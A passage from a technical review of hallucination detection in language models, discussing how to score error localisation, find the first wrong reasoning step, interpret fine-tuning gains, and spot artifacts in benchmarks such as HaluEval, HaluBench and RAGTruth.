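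| Detector | Precision, questions | Recall, questions | F1, questions | F1, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamada and Arase | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to quote errors | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

On answers to questions, the method misses the least but raises many false alarms. One of the researchers also checked 700 words by hand. The detector missed 12 of the 71 words that had no basis in the source, and 32 of the 41 that contradicted it. This is probably because a contradicting word often has a close counterpart in the source. "Twenty" resembles "fifteen", so a method based on similarity can mistake a conflict for support. The example about employers is this kind of error, which the detector handles worst.

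### Scoring the location

Suppose a detector marks the whole sentence about Marie Curie, which has ten words, when only "1905" is wrong. Let $\hat S$ be the set of marked words and $S^*$ the set of wrong ones. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|\hat S|} = \frac{1}{10}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat S \cap S^*|}{|S^*|} = \frac{1}{1}$$

and F1 is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18. Perfect recall is easy to get by marking too much, and the low precision reveals this.

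Papers differ in what they count when scoring a detector. *SOPO* (2026), which trains a model to mark hallucinated spans, counts characters. If a detector marks the whole sentence when only the date is wrong, just 4 of the 54 marked characters are wrong, so its F1 falls to 0.14. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, counts whole spans under two rules, one requiring exact boundaries and one accepting any overlap. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers based on the output of software tools, requires the overlap between the marked span and the wrong span to be at least 75% of the text they cover together. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) reports scores for both words and sentences. The table gives the F1 of three imaginary detectors under these rules, assuming that the rest of the answer is correct and unmarked.

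| What counts as a match | Marks whole sentence | Marks "in 1905" | Marks "Physics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Each character | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Spans with any overlap | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Spans with 75% overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spans with exact boundaries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A detector that flags the wrong word in an incorrect sentence gets full credit when scored by sentence, but one that also flags a harmless "in" gets none under the 75% rule. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same scoring rule.

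Real detectors also do worse when they have to locate errors more precisely. Huang and Lane combined six datasets with human labels, covering tasks from summarization to translation. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.69 for sentences and 0.50 for words. Some of this gap comes from the labels, since it is often unclear where a wrong passage begins and ends. Fine-tuned detectors often did well only on the kind of data they were trained on.

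Planting the errors removes much of this ambiguity. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed facts in English and Chinese texts and tested 14 models on them. On the English texts, GPT-5.4 was 71% accurate at deciding whether a text contained an error (guessing gives 50%), but its F1 score for finding the wrong passage was 0.43. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85% and 0.73.

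A good AUROC for whole answers is even weaker evidence of localisation. If a detector scores each answer by its highest token score, as Obeso and colleagues did for mathematics, shuffling the token scores within every answer doesn't change the AUROC, because each answer keeps its highest score. But in a 100-token answer with one wrong token, the highest score would then fall on that token only 1% of the time. A detector could therefore have an AUROC of 0.95 and no ability to localise errors. Something similar can happen in practice, since the probes of Yuan and colleagues and the circuit-based verifier of Zhao and colleagues could both predict errors before the model had made them, perhaps from the difficulty of the problem.

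The scores for entities in long answers are better evidence, but they have two limitations. Claude had already marked the entities, so false alarms on other words did not count against the probe. The AUROC also compares entities from different answers. If some answers had only false entities and the others only true ones, a probe that only recognised difficult questions would get a perfect score. Comparing true and false entities within the same answer would rule this out.

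### Finding the first wrong step

In a chain of reasoning, the step is often a more natural unit than the word for locating an error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters to find the first error in their own solutions to mathematics, science and common-sense problems. The models were told that their final answer was wrong. In one condition, the model received its solution as numbered steps and had to name the first wrong one. In the other, it received the solution as continuous text and had to quote the words where the error began.

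With continuous text, 26.9% of the localisations failed, compared with 0.8% for numbered steps. "Failed" means only that the quotation did not match the text or that the model gave no valid step number. Writing a number is easier than copying a passage exactly, so much of the improvement probably comes from the answer format.

A fairer comparison uses only the solutions for which both formats gave a usable location. Models with at least 14 billion parameters pointed to a place after the first error 25% of the time with numbered steps and 30% without. The three smaller models showed no clear benefit, and they pointed too late 38 to 66% of the time even with numbered steps. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so only 8% of the time. Dividing the reasoning into steps seems to help larger models find errors, but by much less than the fall in failures suggests.

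Samanta and colleagues had no human labels for the first error, so they used the verdicts of three Claude models. All three agreed on 68% of the solutions, so some of the locations judged "late" may be correct. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researcher knows where they start. In Qiu and colleagues' records of agents at work, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 76% accurate at naming the earliest wrong step in English, but only 55% in Chinese.

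### Where an error arises and where it becomes visible

In an example from Samanta and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines. It chose a wrong method in step 3 but blamed step 4, one step too late. When it restarted from step 4, it kept the wrong method and got another wrong answer. It then blamed step 3, restarted from there, and found the correct distance. Across all the models, restarting before the first error led to a correct answer 2.7 times as often as restarting after it. Easier problems may account for part of this difference, since a model is more likely to both locate and correct its errors on them.

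Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, developed a method for tracing an error back to its origin. A language model checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it is a sound basis for the next. The method then rewrites up to five suspect steps, one at a time, and checks whether each rewritten step fits the steps around it. With Qwen2.5-72B, it found the first error in 77% of faulty solutions to school-level problems, compared with 71% for a method that only checks forwards. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods tied. On medical reasoning with Qwen2.5-32B, the new method found 40% of first errors, compared with 28% for the forward-only method, but it also rejected more of the correct solutions (29% compared with 18%). Its advantage was greatest for long calculations, where an error has more steps to spread through.

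Rewriting a step and checking the text around it is a weak test of where an error began. Suppose a patient weighs 60 kg and needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram. The model writes that the patient weighs 80 kg, calculates 5 × 80 = 400 mg, and recommends 400 mg. A detector highlights "400". Replacing 400 with the correct 300 would fix the recommendation, but so would replacing 80 with 60 and letting the model continue, so a corrected final answer doesn't show which step introduced the error.

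A better intervention is to correct the weight and have the model redo the calculation. If it now gets 300, the highlighted step had only inherited the error. If the dose is still wrong, the calculation has an error of its own. Because the model's answers can vary by chance, the researcher should repeat this many times and compare the results with reruns that keep the wrong weight. *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for multimodal medical models, similarly replaces one or more stages of a model's reasoning with a correct version, has the model continue, and measures the errors that remain. Without such an intervention, it is easy to infer a connection that isn't there. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, cautions that neither a repeated error nor a monitoring signal can establish that a later step reused an earlier mistake.

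The same problem arises within a sentence. Marie Curie won her 1911 Nobel Prize alone, so if a model writes that she "shared her 1911 Nobel Prize with", any name that follows is wrong. An entity detector would probably highlight the name, but the mistake began with "shared". Earlier text can also cause a model to misstate a fact it otherwise knows, as *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes for reasoning models. In that case, the false words are the ones to correct, even though the earlier text caused the error.

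The hidden state at a token is also computed only after the model has generated that token. If "1905" is a single token, the model generated it using the hidden state at the previous word, "in", so a high probe score at "1905" may only reflect how the model processed the year afterward.

Activation patching could help find where the model chose the year. Before the model writes the year, a researcher would replace its hidden states, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run in which it writes "1903". If a change at one position produces "1903" and equally large changes elsewhere do not, the hidden state at that position helped cause the error. A change at "1905" itself comes too late to alter the year, however high the probe's score there. Obeso and colleagues did not run this test, so their highlights show where an error can be detected but not where it arose.

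## Do internal changes explain why fine-tuning improves error detection?

A fine-tuned detector usually scores higher than the model it started from, but we can't tell from the score what training changed inside the model. Suppose a model flags 40% of false statements before training and 80% afterwards. Four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Example | Prediction |
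|---|---|---|
| New mechanism | The model now redoes a sum before judging it | Components that had no effect on the original model's verdict now affect it |
| Stronger use of an existing mechanism | The model already compared two numbers, and the comparison now has more influence on its verdict | The same components matter in both models, and a probe can find the error signal in the original model |
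| Shifted threshold or output format | The model answers "wrong" more readily, or in a form that is easier to score | A shifted threshold changes detection and false alarms in the same direction |
| Shortcut | The model flags awkward wording that the planting of errors left behind | The gain disappears when the errors come from another source |

The explanations can overlap. A shortcut, for instance, may depend on new components or on old ones.

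A shifted threshold is easy to mistake for better detection. Suppose a detector gives three wrong texts scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.35, gives three correct texts scores of 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1, and flags everything above 0.5. It catches one error with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.5. If training adds 0.2 to every score, the detector catches all three errors with one false alarm, and its F1 rises to 0.86. The AUROC is 0.78 in both cases because the order of the texts has not changed.

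A shifted threshold alone therefore can't raise AUROC, but a change of format still can if the detector uses statistics of the model's outputs.

### Fine-tuning the model that answers

In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B to answer questions, not to detect errors. They then measured how well existing detectors could pick out the models' wrong answers. Two of the question sets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, test facts a model has stored, while the third, SQuAD, supplies a passage that contains the answer. The researchers trained each model on each question set with LoRA and with two variants of it, DoRA and PiSSA.

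The study tested seven detectors that use only the model's outputs. Three, including semantic entropy, measure agreement among ten sampled answers. Two measure the probability the model assigned to its answer, and two measure the uncertainty of its token predictions.

Accuracy rose by at most 6.1 percentage points. Averaged over the three training methods, the AUROC of the agreement and confidence detectors rose in all nine combinations, though some gains were tiny. The largest gain, 14.2 points, was for Qwen on SQuAD with a detector that counts how many samples support the model's answer. Results for the other two detectors were mixed, and one got worse in four combinations. Training all the weights produced much the same pattern as LoRA, which trains only a small added set, so the gains do not depend on LoRA.

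If these gains came from a clearer error signal inside the models, probes should have improved too. Hu and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states at the second-to-last token of each answer. The table compares the AUROC of these probes and semantic entropy. The "after" columns are averages over the three training methods.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, before | Semantic entropy, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
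|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.701 | 0.747 | 0.753 | 0.724 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.815 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.855 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.715 | 0.774 | 0.710 | 0.755 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.743 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.832 | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.866 |
| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.736 | 0.741 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.705 | 0.770 | 0.775 | 0.726 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.882 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
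| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.683 | 0.755 | 0.781 | 0.755 |

On NQ-Open, the probe got worse for all three models. For Llama, it fell from 0.753 to between 0.706 and 0.744, depending on the training method. Averaged over the nine rows, semantic entropy rose from 0.741 to 0.801, while the probe barely changed, from 0.783 to 0.781. Fine-tuning seems mostly to have made the outputs reflect information the hidden states already contained. Llama is an exception on TriviaQA and SQuAD, where the probe gained almost as much as semantic entropy.

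The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Each model answered the questions itself, so the right and wrong answers differ before and after training. Llama's answers on NQ-Open also shrank from about 12 tokens to 5, so the second-to-last token may play a different role in the answer. The researchers discarded refusals, which made up 5.9% of the original Llama's responses on NQ-Open and almost none of the fine-tuned models'. If the fine-tuned models guessed on these questions instead, they may have produced errors that are easy to detect. Discarding refusals cannot explain the gains on SQuAD, where the models almost never refused.

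### Do uniform answers explain the gain?

Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to less varied answers. A uniform format could help semantic entropy because the program that groups answers by meaning puts two answers together only if each implies the other. If six sampled answers are "Paris" and four are "Paris, on the Seine", the program may form two groups and give a correct answer an entropy of 0.67 instead of 0.

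To separate the effect of the answer format from that of the change in weights, the researchers prompted the original Llama model with a few questions and short answers before each test question. The table gives the standard deviation of answer length in tokens and the average AUROC of the three agreement detectors.

| Questions | Measure | Original | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
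| NQ-Open | Variation in length | 5.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| | AUROC | 0.727 | 0.709 | 0.752 |
| TriviaQA | Variation in length | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| | AUROC | 0.845 | 0.833 | 0.868 |
| SQuAD | Variation in length | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| | AUROC | 0.701 | 0.747 | 0.744 |

On SQuAD, the examples alone produced as large a gain as fine-tuning, so a change of format may be enough to explain the gain. On the other two datasets, the examples slightly lowered the AUROC. Hu and colleagues infer that only a change in weights can make answers uniform and improve detection on those two datasets. But on NQ-Open the examples made answer lengths more varied, so the control did not test whether a uniform format would have been enough to improve detection. The length measure also seems to compare answers to different questions, whereas the detectors depend on variation among ten answers to the same question.

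Training a model to give more varied answers can also improve detection. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama 3 8B gave the same wrong answer ten times for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. Semantic entropy cannot detect these cases. They fine-tuned three models on several rewordings of each correct answer. The AUROC of semantic entropy rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with eight of the nine after ordinary fine-tuning.

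A detector based on agreement between sampled answers improves if the answers agree more when the model is right or less when it is wrong. Hu and colleagues' training may have increased agreement on right answers, while Li and colleagues' training mainly reduced agreement on wrong ones. Before training, one of Li and colleagues' models was asked the colour of a team's uniforms, which were white, and answered "Orange" all nine times. After training, its answers included crimson, deep blue, and black and gold.

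These answers are easier to flag but no more accurate. On TriviaQA, the training reduced Llama's accuracy from 69% to 61%. Some of the gain in AUROC may therefore come from easily detected errors on questions that the model used to answer correctly.

### Fine-tuning a detector

A model trained directly on labelled errors can learn how common they are as well as what they look like. In SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane found that fine-tuned detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. The table gives word-level F1 on two sets of summaries, one from RAGTruth and an older one compiled by Zhou and colleagues.

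| Detector | RAGTruth, 3% of words hallucinated | Older summaries, 47% of words hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on RAGTruth, where hallucinations are rare | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Fine-tuned on PsiloQA, where 96% of texts contain one | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5-mini with instructions only | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth flags too little on other data, and the one trained on PsiloQA flags too much where errors are rare. At least part of the problem seems to be that each detector's threshold suits only its training data. The scoring may exaggerate the effect, since it averages F1 over texts and appears to give an error-free text a score of 1 if the detector flags nothing in it. A detector that never flagged anything would then score 0.80 on a dataset where 80% of the texts are error-free, but only 0.09 on the older summaries, 91% of which contain a hallucination.

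In an extreme case, a model can learn to give the same verdict almost every time. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) planted errors such as the wrong president's name in Japanese newspaper articles and trained models to find them. After they fine-tuned all the weights of a small Gemma 4 model, it responded to most test articles with "There are no factual errors." Its word-level precision was 98%, but its recall was 7%. About a third of the training articles had no planted error, so this sentence was probably by far the most common answer in the training data.

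Training a small set of added weights avoided this collapse. It raised Gemma's F1 from 0.15 to 0.31 and a Japanese version of Qwen3's from 0.11 to 0.36. GPT-5.4 reached 0.52 without fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned Qwen beat it on errors that could be spotted from the grammar or the replaced word, such as a financial period running from "April to April". Some of Qwen's gain may therefore come from a shortcut, which is a risk whenever a benchmark's planted errors leave traces in the text.

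### A checker with known gaps

The best evidence on what a fine-tuned detector has learned comes from tests that differ from the training data in known ways. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) trained EuroLLM-1.7B, a small multilingual model, to compare farm machinery manuals with their translations into 24 languages. The model had to answer "Same meaning." or describe the difference. Its training data contained about 9,000 translations with a planted error and 8,300 without one.

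Excluding errors made by removing a condition, such as "after cleaning", detection of planted errors rose from 22% to 90% after fine-tuning. Flags on unmodified translations fell from 19% to 3%. A lower threshold for flagging errors would have increased both rates, so it cannot explain the result. The answer format cannot explain it either. The original model often ignored the required format, but when Oksanen also counted its other answers that mentioned a difference, the gain shrank only from 68 to 66 percentage points.

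The checker's ability transferred better for some types of error than for others. In the table, ranges for numbers and units cover three training runs, and the range for words covers four types of error.

| Planted change | Relation to training | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite words, weaker obligations, missing negations or conditions | Same types, planted by a different model | 93–98% |
| A number ten times larger | Training doubled numbers, halved them or multiplied them by 1.5 | 86–95% |
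| A number ten times smaller | As above | 4–55% |
| "kW" changed to "W" | Training used other pairs, such as mm and m | 10–30% |
| "Nm" changed to "N" | As above | 0% |

The checker seems to have learned something closer to the particular changes in its training data than to a general mechanism for comparing numbers, which should catch a change from 30 to 3 as easily as one from 30 to 300. Its errors on real translations also revealed a shortcut. Oksanen reviewed 20 of the checker's flags on unmodified Finnish text and found that 19 were false alarms. In ten, the checker had treated "tulee", a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, as a weaker "should". The other nine involved negations that the translator had expressed differently.

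Oksanen also trained a copy of the same model to translate the manuals back into English, so that an English reader could look for errors. This made some errors much harder to find. The original model preserved 94% of weakened obligations in English, but the fine-tuned model preserved only 30%. The fine-tuned model usually restored the "must" that English manuals normally contain, even when the translation had "should". Standard scores for translation quality also rose. Training on manuals had opposite effects on error detection, probably because one task rewarded the model for reporting differences and the other for reproducing the expected English. The training data also differed, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

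### Training a model to correct itself

Sometimes a model can already correct an error but usually doesn't. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and checked whether the model went on to reach the right result. The "blind spot" is the relative loss of accuracy when the error is in the model's answer:

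$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

If a model reaches the right result 20% of the time when the error is in its own answer and 80% of the time when the error is the user's, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

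Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 worked solutions from a collection in which models often notice and correct their own mistakes. This reduced the blind spot by 76%. On school-level mathematics problems, for example, it fell from 97% to 35%. More than 98% of the training examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably did not learn a shortcut specific to these problems. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by an average of 89% across the 14 models. The models must therefore have already been able to correct many of these errors, which supports the idea that training made Llama better at using an ability it already had.

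However, a model can get better at correcting errors without getting better at detecting them. Tsui measured the blind spot only on faulty answers, so a model that learned to reconsider everything would score better even if it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Tsui also planted the errors in these answers. When models saw their own natural errors in a user's message, they corrected only 4 to 11% of them, so this kind of training may help less in ordinary use.

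In the original Llama and a Qwen model, Tsui found a direction in the hidden states that distinguishes an error in the user's message from one in the model's answer. Steering along it made the models correct more of the errors in their own answers. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states in this direction, so correction can apparently start in at least two ways. The fine-tuning result concerns only behaviour, so it does not show which of these the training strengthened.

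### Comparing the model before and after training

To identify a mechanism, researchers need to compare the internals of the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash and colleagues, 2024) did this for entity tracking, the task of following which item is where in a description. Three fine-tuned models still contained the original model's circuit, which worked in the same way but had some added components. The fine-tuned models improved because this existing mechanism became stronger. Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied only one task.

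A limited search found no study that makes this comparison for a fine-tuned error detector. The closest evidence is from Bertolazzi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. The mathematical version of Qwen-2.5-1.5B was much better than the ordinary version at catching single errors, but even worse than the ordinary version when the same wrong number appeared twice. This pattern would fit if the mathematical training strengthened the comparison of written numbers without adding a check of the sum itself. Four kinds of experiment could test this explanation and the alternatives.

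To compare the two models' circuits, researchers can extract one from each model with edge attribution patching and count the connections they share. If the original model's circuit has 100 connections, the fine-tuned model's has 120, and 80 appear in both, the overlap is 80 out of 140, or 57%. This number needs a baseline, because two circuits extracted from the same model with different prompts will also differ. A high overlap suggests that the mechanism is the same, but a shared connection may carry different information after training.

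*Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to change a model's circuits. On four tasks in Mistral-7B, methods that used only the original model predicted the fully fine-tuned model's circuits less well than a method designed to anticipate the effects of training. The paper is not about error detectors, but it suggests that the stability Prakash and colleagues found may not hold in every case.

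**Patching between models.** Two models with the same architecture can process the same text, and researchers can copy the output of one component from the fine-tuned model into the original. Let $D$ be the logit for "invalid" minus the logit for "valid". The share of the training effect that the component restores is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{original}}}{D_{\text{fine-tuned}} - D_{\text{original}}}$$

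Suppose that on a faulty solution, $D$ is −1 in the original model and 3 in the fine-tuned one. If copying one attention head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original raises $D$ to 2, then $R$ is 3/4. Researchers should repeat the test on a correct solution. If $D$ rises just as much there, the head pushes the model towards "invalid" whether or not there is an error, as a shifted threshold would. If $D$ rises only on faulty solutions, the head carries information about the error.

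Amplifying the head's own output in the original model can help distinguish an existing mechanism from a new one. If amplification has a similar effect to copying in the fine-tuned head's output, training probably strengthened a signal that was already there. If only the copied output has an effect, the head may now compute something new. If the copied output has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because training may also have changed how later layers use the head's output.

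Researchers can test which layers the gain from fine-tuning depends on by removing the added weights from a few layers at a time. LoRA makes this fairly easy because it leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a product of two small matrices, so the model uses $W + BA$. Setting $BA$ to zero in one layer restores that layer's original weights. If removing the added weights from layers 10 to 14 lowers a detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.72, but removing them from other layers hardly changes it, the gain depends on the weights added to layers 10 to 14.

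The reverse test adds the trained weights to the original model only in layers 10 to 14. If the AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.85, changing these layers is enough to produce most of the gain. Both tests are useful because removing weights can also disrupt later layers that adapted to them during training. The researchers should therefore check that the model still performs normally on other tasks.

If a probe on the original model finds errors about as well as the fine-tuned detector, the necessary information was present before training. This test requires both to judge the same texts, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiment each model judged its own answers. For false names and dates, most of the information seems to have been there already. On Llama 3.3 70B, the LoRA version of Obeso and colleagues' probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the linear version, which reads the original model.

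Fine-tuning can make a larger difference to how well a linear probe detects errors. O'Neill and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 correct endings from ContraTales, their test with self-contradictory stories, without any labelled errors. The F1 of a probe on the model's hidden states then rose from 0.75 to 0.89. The model may have become better at following the stories, but it may also have learned the style of correct endings, which would make other endings stand out whether or not they contradicted anything. Testing the probe on contradictions from another source would help decide between these explanations.

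Oksanen's checker would be a good subject for all four experiments because it misses such specific kinds of errors. Researchers could probe the original EuroLLM while it reads a manual that gives a torque of 85 Nm and a translation that gives 85 N. If the probe reliably detects such mismatches, the model already has the information and training failed to connect it to the verdict. More varied training errors might then be enough to fix the problem. If the probe fails, the model may not compare the units at all, although a linear probe could also miss a nonlinear signal. In Oksanen's tests, a simple program that compares numbers and units caught every planted change of this kind, but it also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as "N·m" for "Nm".

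## Do detectors read the model's state or the quirks of the test data?

A detector can score well without recognising errors if the right and wrong answers in its test data differ in some other way. For example, if most right answers are a single name and most wrong ones are a full sentence, counting words is enough to tell most of them apart. A probe could learn a similar shortcut, since hidden states also contain information about length, wording and format.

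In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that such differences explain much of the reported progress in hallucination detection. They tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B. They also tested four of the methods on two of the datasets with eleven other models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, put a correct and a hallucinated answer in the same prompt. To measure how well hallucinations can be detected from wording alone, they built a baseline that doesn't use the model. It counts the words in the hallucinated answer and in the reference answer, weights rare words more heavily, and computes the cosine similarity between the two sets of weighted counts. On HaluEval, it reached an AUROC of 0.98. The table compares this baseline with five of the methods.

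| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.77 | – |
| SAPLMA (linear version) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
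| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own linear probe on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. Activation variance is a probe on how much the hidden state varies across ten sampled answers. SelfCheckGPT checks ten sampled answers for contradictions, and PRISM is a probe that uses a prompt about truth.

On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. They conclude that most detectors, with the exception of supervised probes on upper layers, fail once the artifacts are removed, and that RAGTruth remains unsolved.

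### Problems with the comparison

The RAGTruth claim does not match the paper's own results, in which activation variance scored 0.78 and PRISM 0.39. The 0.78 is also hard to explain, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they generated all text at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Ten samples would then be identical, so their variance would be zero and SelfCheckGPT would have no contradictions to find. Either this description or the scores must be wrong, so the low scores of sampling-based methods are poor evidence against those methods.

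Other reported results are also inconsistent. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results but 0.89 in a table meant to verify them. MIND, an earlier detector, never scores above 0.67, but *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports 0.861 and 0.945 for it on two other models. Differences between the datasets may explain some of that gap, but so could faults in the reimplementation.

The text baseline has a more basic flaw, because it needs the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "New York City" and the hallucinated answer is "Albany, New York". They share two of their three words, so their similarity is 2/3 if all words have equal weight, while the reference compared with itself scores 1. Comparison with the reference is enough to separate these answers, so the baseline's 0.98 doesn't show that the wording alone reveals which answer is wrong. The published formula also gives one number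 per pair of answers, so it is unclear how the correct answers got their scores.

The study's best evidence is that DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the test was rerun with the model's own answers to the HaluEval questions. The score may have fallen partly because natural errors are less blatant than planted ones, but a detector that scores 0.62 on natural errors would still be of little practical use.

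### Where the answers came from

In the dataset that *HaluEval* (2023) introduced, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on request and a filter kept the difficult ones. The correct answers come from HotpotQA, an older dataset. A test can put factual and hallucinated content in separate prompts, as in the version that *aiXamine* (2025) describes. Lee and colleagues also recorded a separate hidden state for each answer, so the objection about shared prompts does not apply to their study.

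A probe shown one answer at a time can still use differences between the two authors, such as answer length. One hallucinated answer in HaluEval is the sentence "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York", whereas HotpotQA's answers are often just a name or a short phrase. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), detectors that read answers written by other models scored almost 1.0 on HaluEval but 0.81 to 0.84 on the natural errors in RAGTruth. This gap is consistent with errors made on request leaving traces, though such errors may also be easier to recognise.

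Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe HaluBench as a set of answers that the model generated freely. But Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, explain that they assembled HaluBench from existing data:

- about 10,000 items from HaluEval
- 900 answers from RAGTruth
- 4,000 items from four question sets, including finance and medicine, of which half are reference answers and half are versions that GPT-4o altered to make them subtly wrong.

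None of the models in PARALLAX wrote the answers in HaluBench, and two thirds of the items come from HaluEval, which the study treats as contaminated. The text baseline scores 0.77 on HaluBench, although one of the paper's figures puts it at about 0.50. The probes' score of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that they detect anything about how a model generates an error. SAPLMA also scored 0.91 on HaluBench but 0.54 on HaluEval, which is odd given how much the datasets overlap. The gap seems more likely to come from how the study presented the answers, or from a mistake in the code, than from a difference in the errors.

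RAGTruth does contain natural errors. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three versions of Llama 2) answer questions, summarise news and describe businesses, using only the supplied text or data. Two people labelled each answer, and they agreed 91.8% of the time. Hussain and Kantarcioglu probed none of these six models, so their RAGTruth results come from models reading text that other models wrote. Those results cannot show that a model's hidden states lack an error signal when the model itself writes the error.

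### What a high score on RAGTruth measures

Other detectors tested on RAGTruth answers score much higher than PARALLAX suggests is possible. Rathmayr and colleagues reached 0.88 to 0.89, although they chose some settings using the test data. *SIRIN* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting hallucinations, reports 0.83 to 0.88 for its best probes, depending on the task. The amount of training data may explain part of the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers in total, while RAGTruth has about 15,000 for training alone.

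These higher scores also need checking. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues noticed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) that the hallucination rate in RAGTruth depends heavily on the task. It is highest for descriptions of businesses, known as data-to-text writing, partly because Niu and colleagues count it as a hallucination when an answer treats a missing value as "no".

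Dubanowska and colleagues built a naive classifier that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else. They tested it on answers by Llama-2-7B, with 150 answers per task. Of these, 123 data-to-text answers contained a hallucination, compared with 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries. The classifier therefore flags 123 of 226 hallucinated answers (54.4%) and 27 of 224 correct ones (12.1%). With ties counting as half,

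$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{0.544 + (1 - 0.121)}{2} = 0.71$$

SAPLMA scored 0.70 on the same answers, and ReDeEP, which compares copying from the source with stored knowledge, scored 0.73 to 0.75. A probe could easily use this shortcut, because data-to-text prompts contain JSON and a logistic regression on the last layer recognised them perfectly.

Detectors can also take a shortcut by recognizing which model wrote an answer. In data-to-text writing, Llama-2-13B hallucinated in 983 of 1,033 answers and GPT-4 in only 290. Niu and colleagues' counts can be used to calculate the AUROC of a detector that ranks answers only by the hallucination rate of the model that wrote them. The table compares this AUROC with those of the best probes in *SIRIN*.

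| Task | Writer's identity only | Best probe in *SIRIN* |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Data-to-text | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Summaries | 0.78 | 0.83 |

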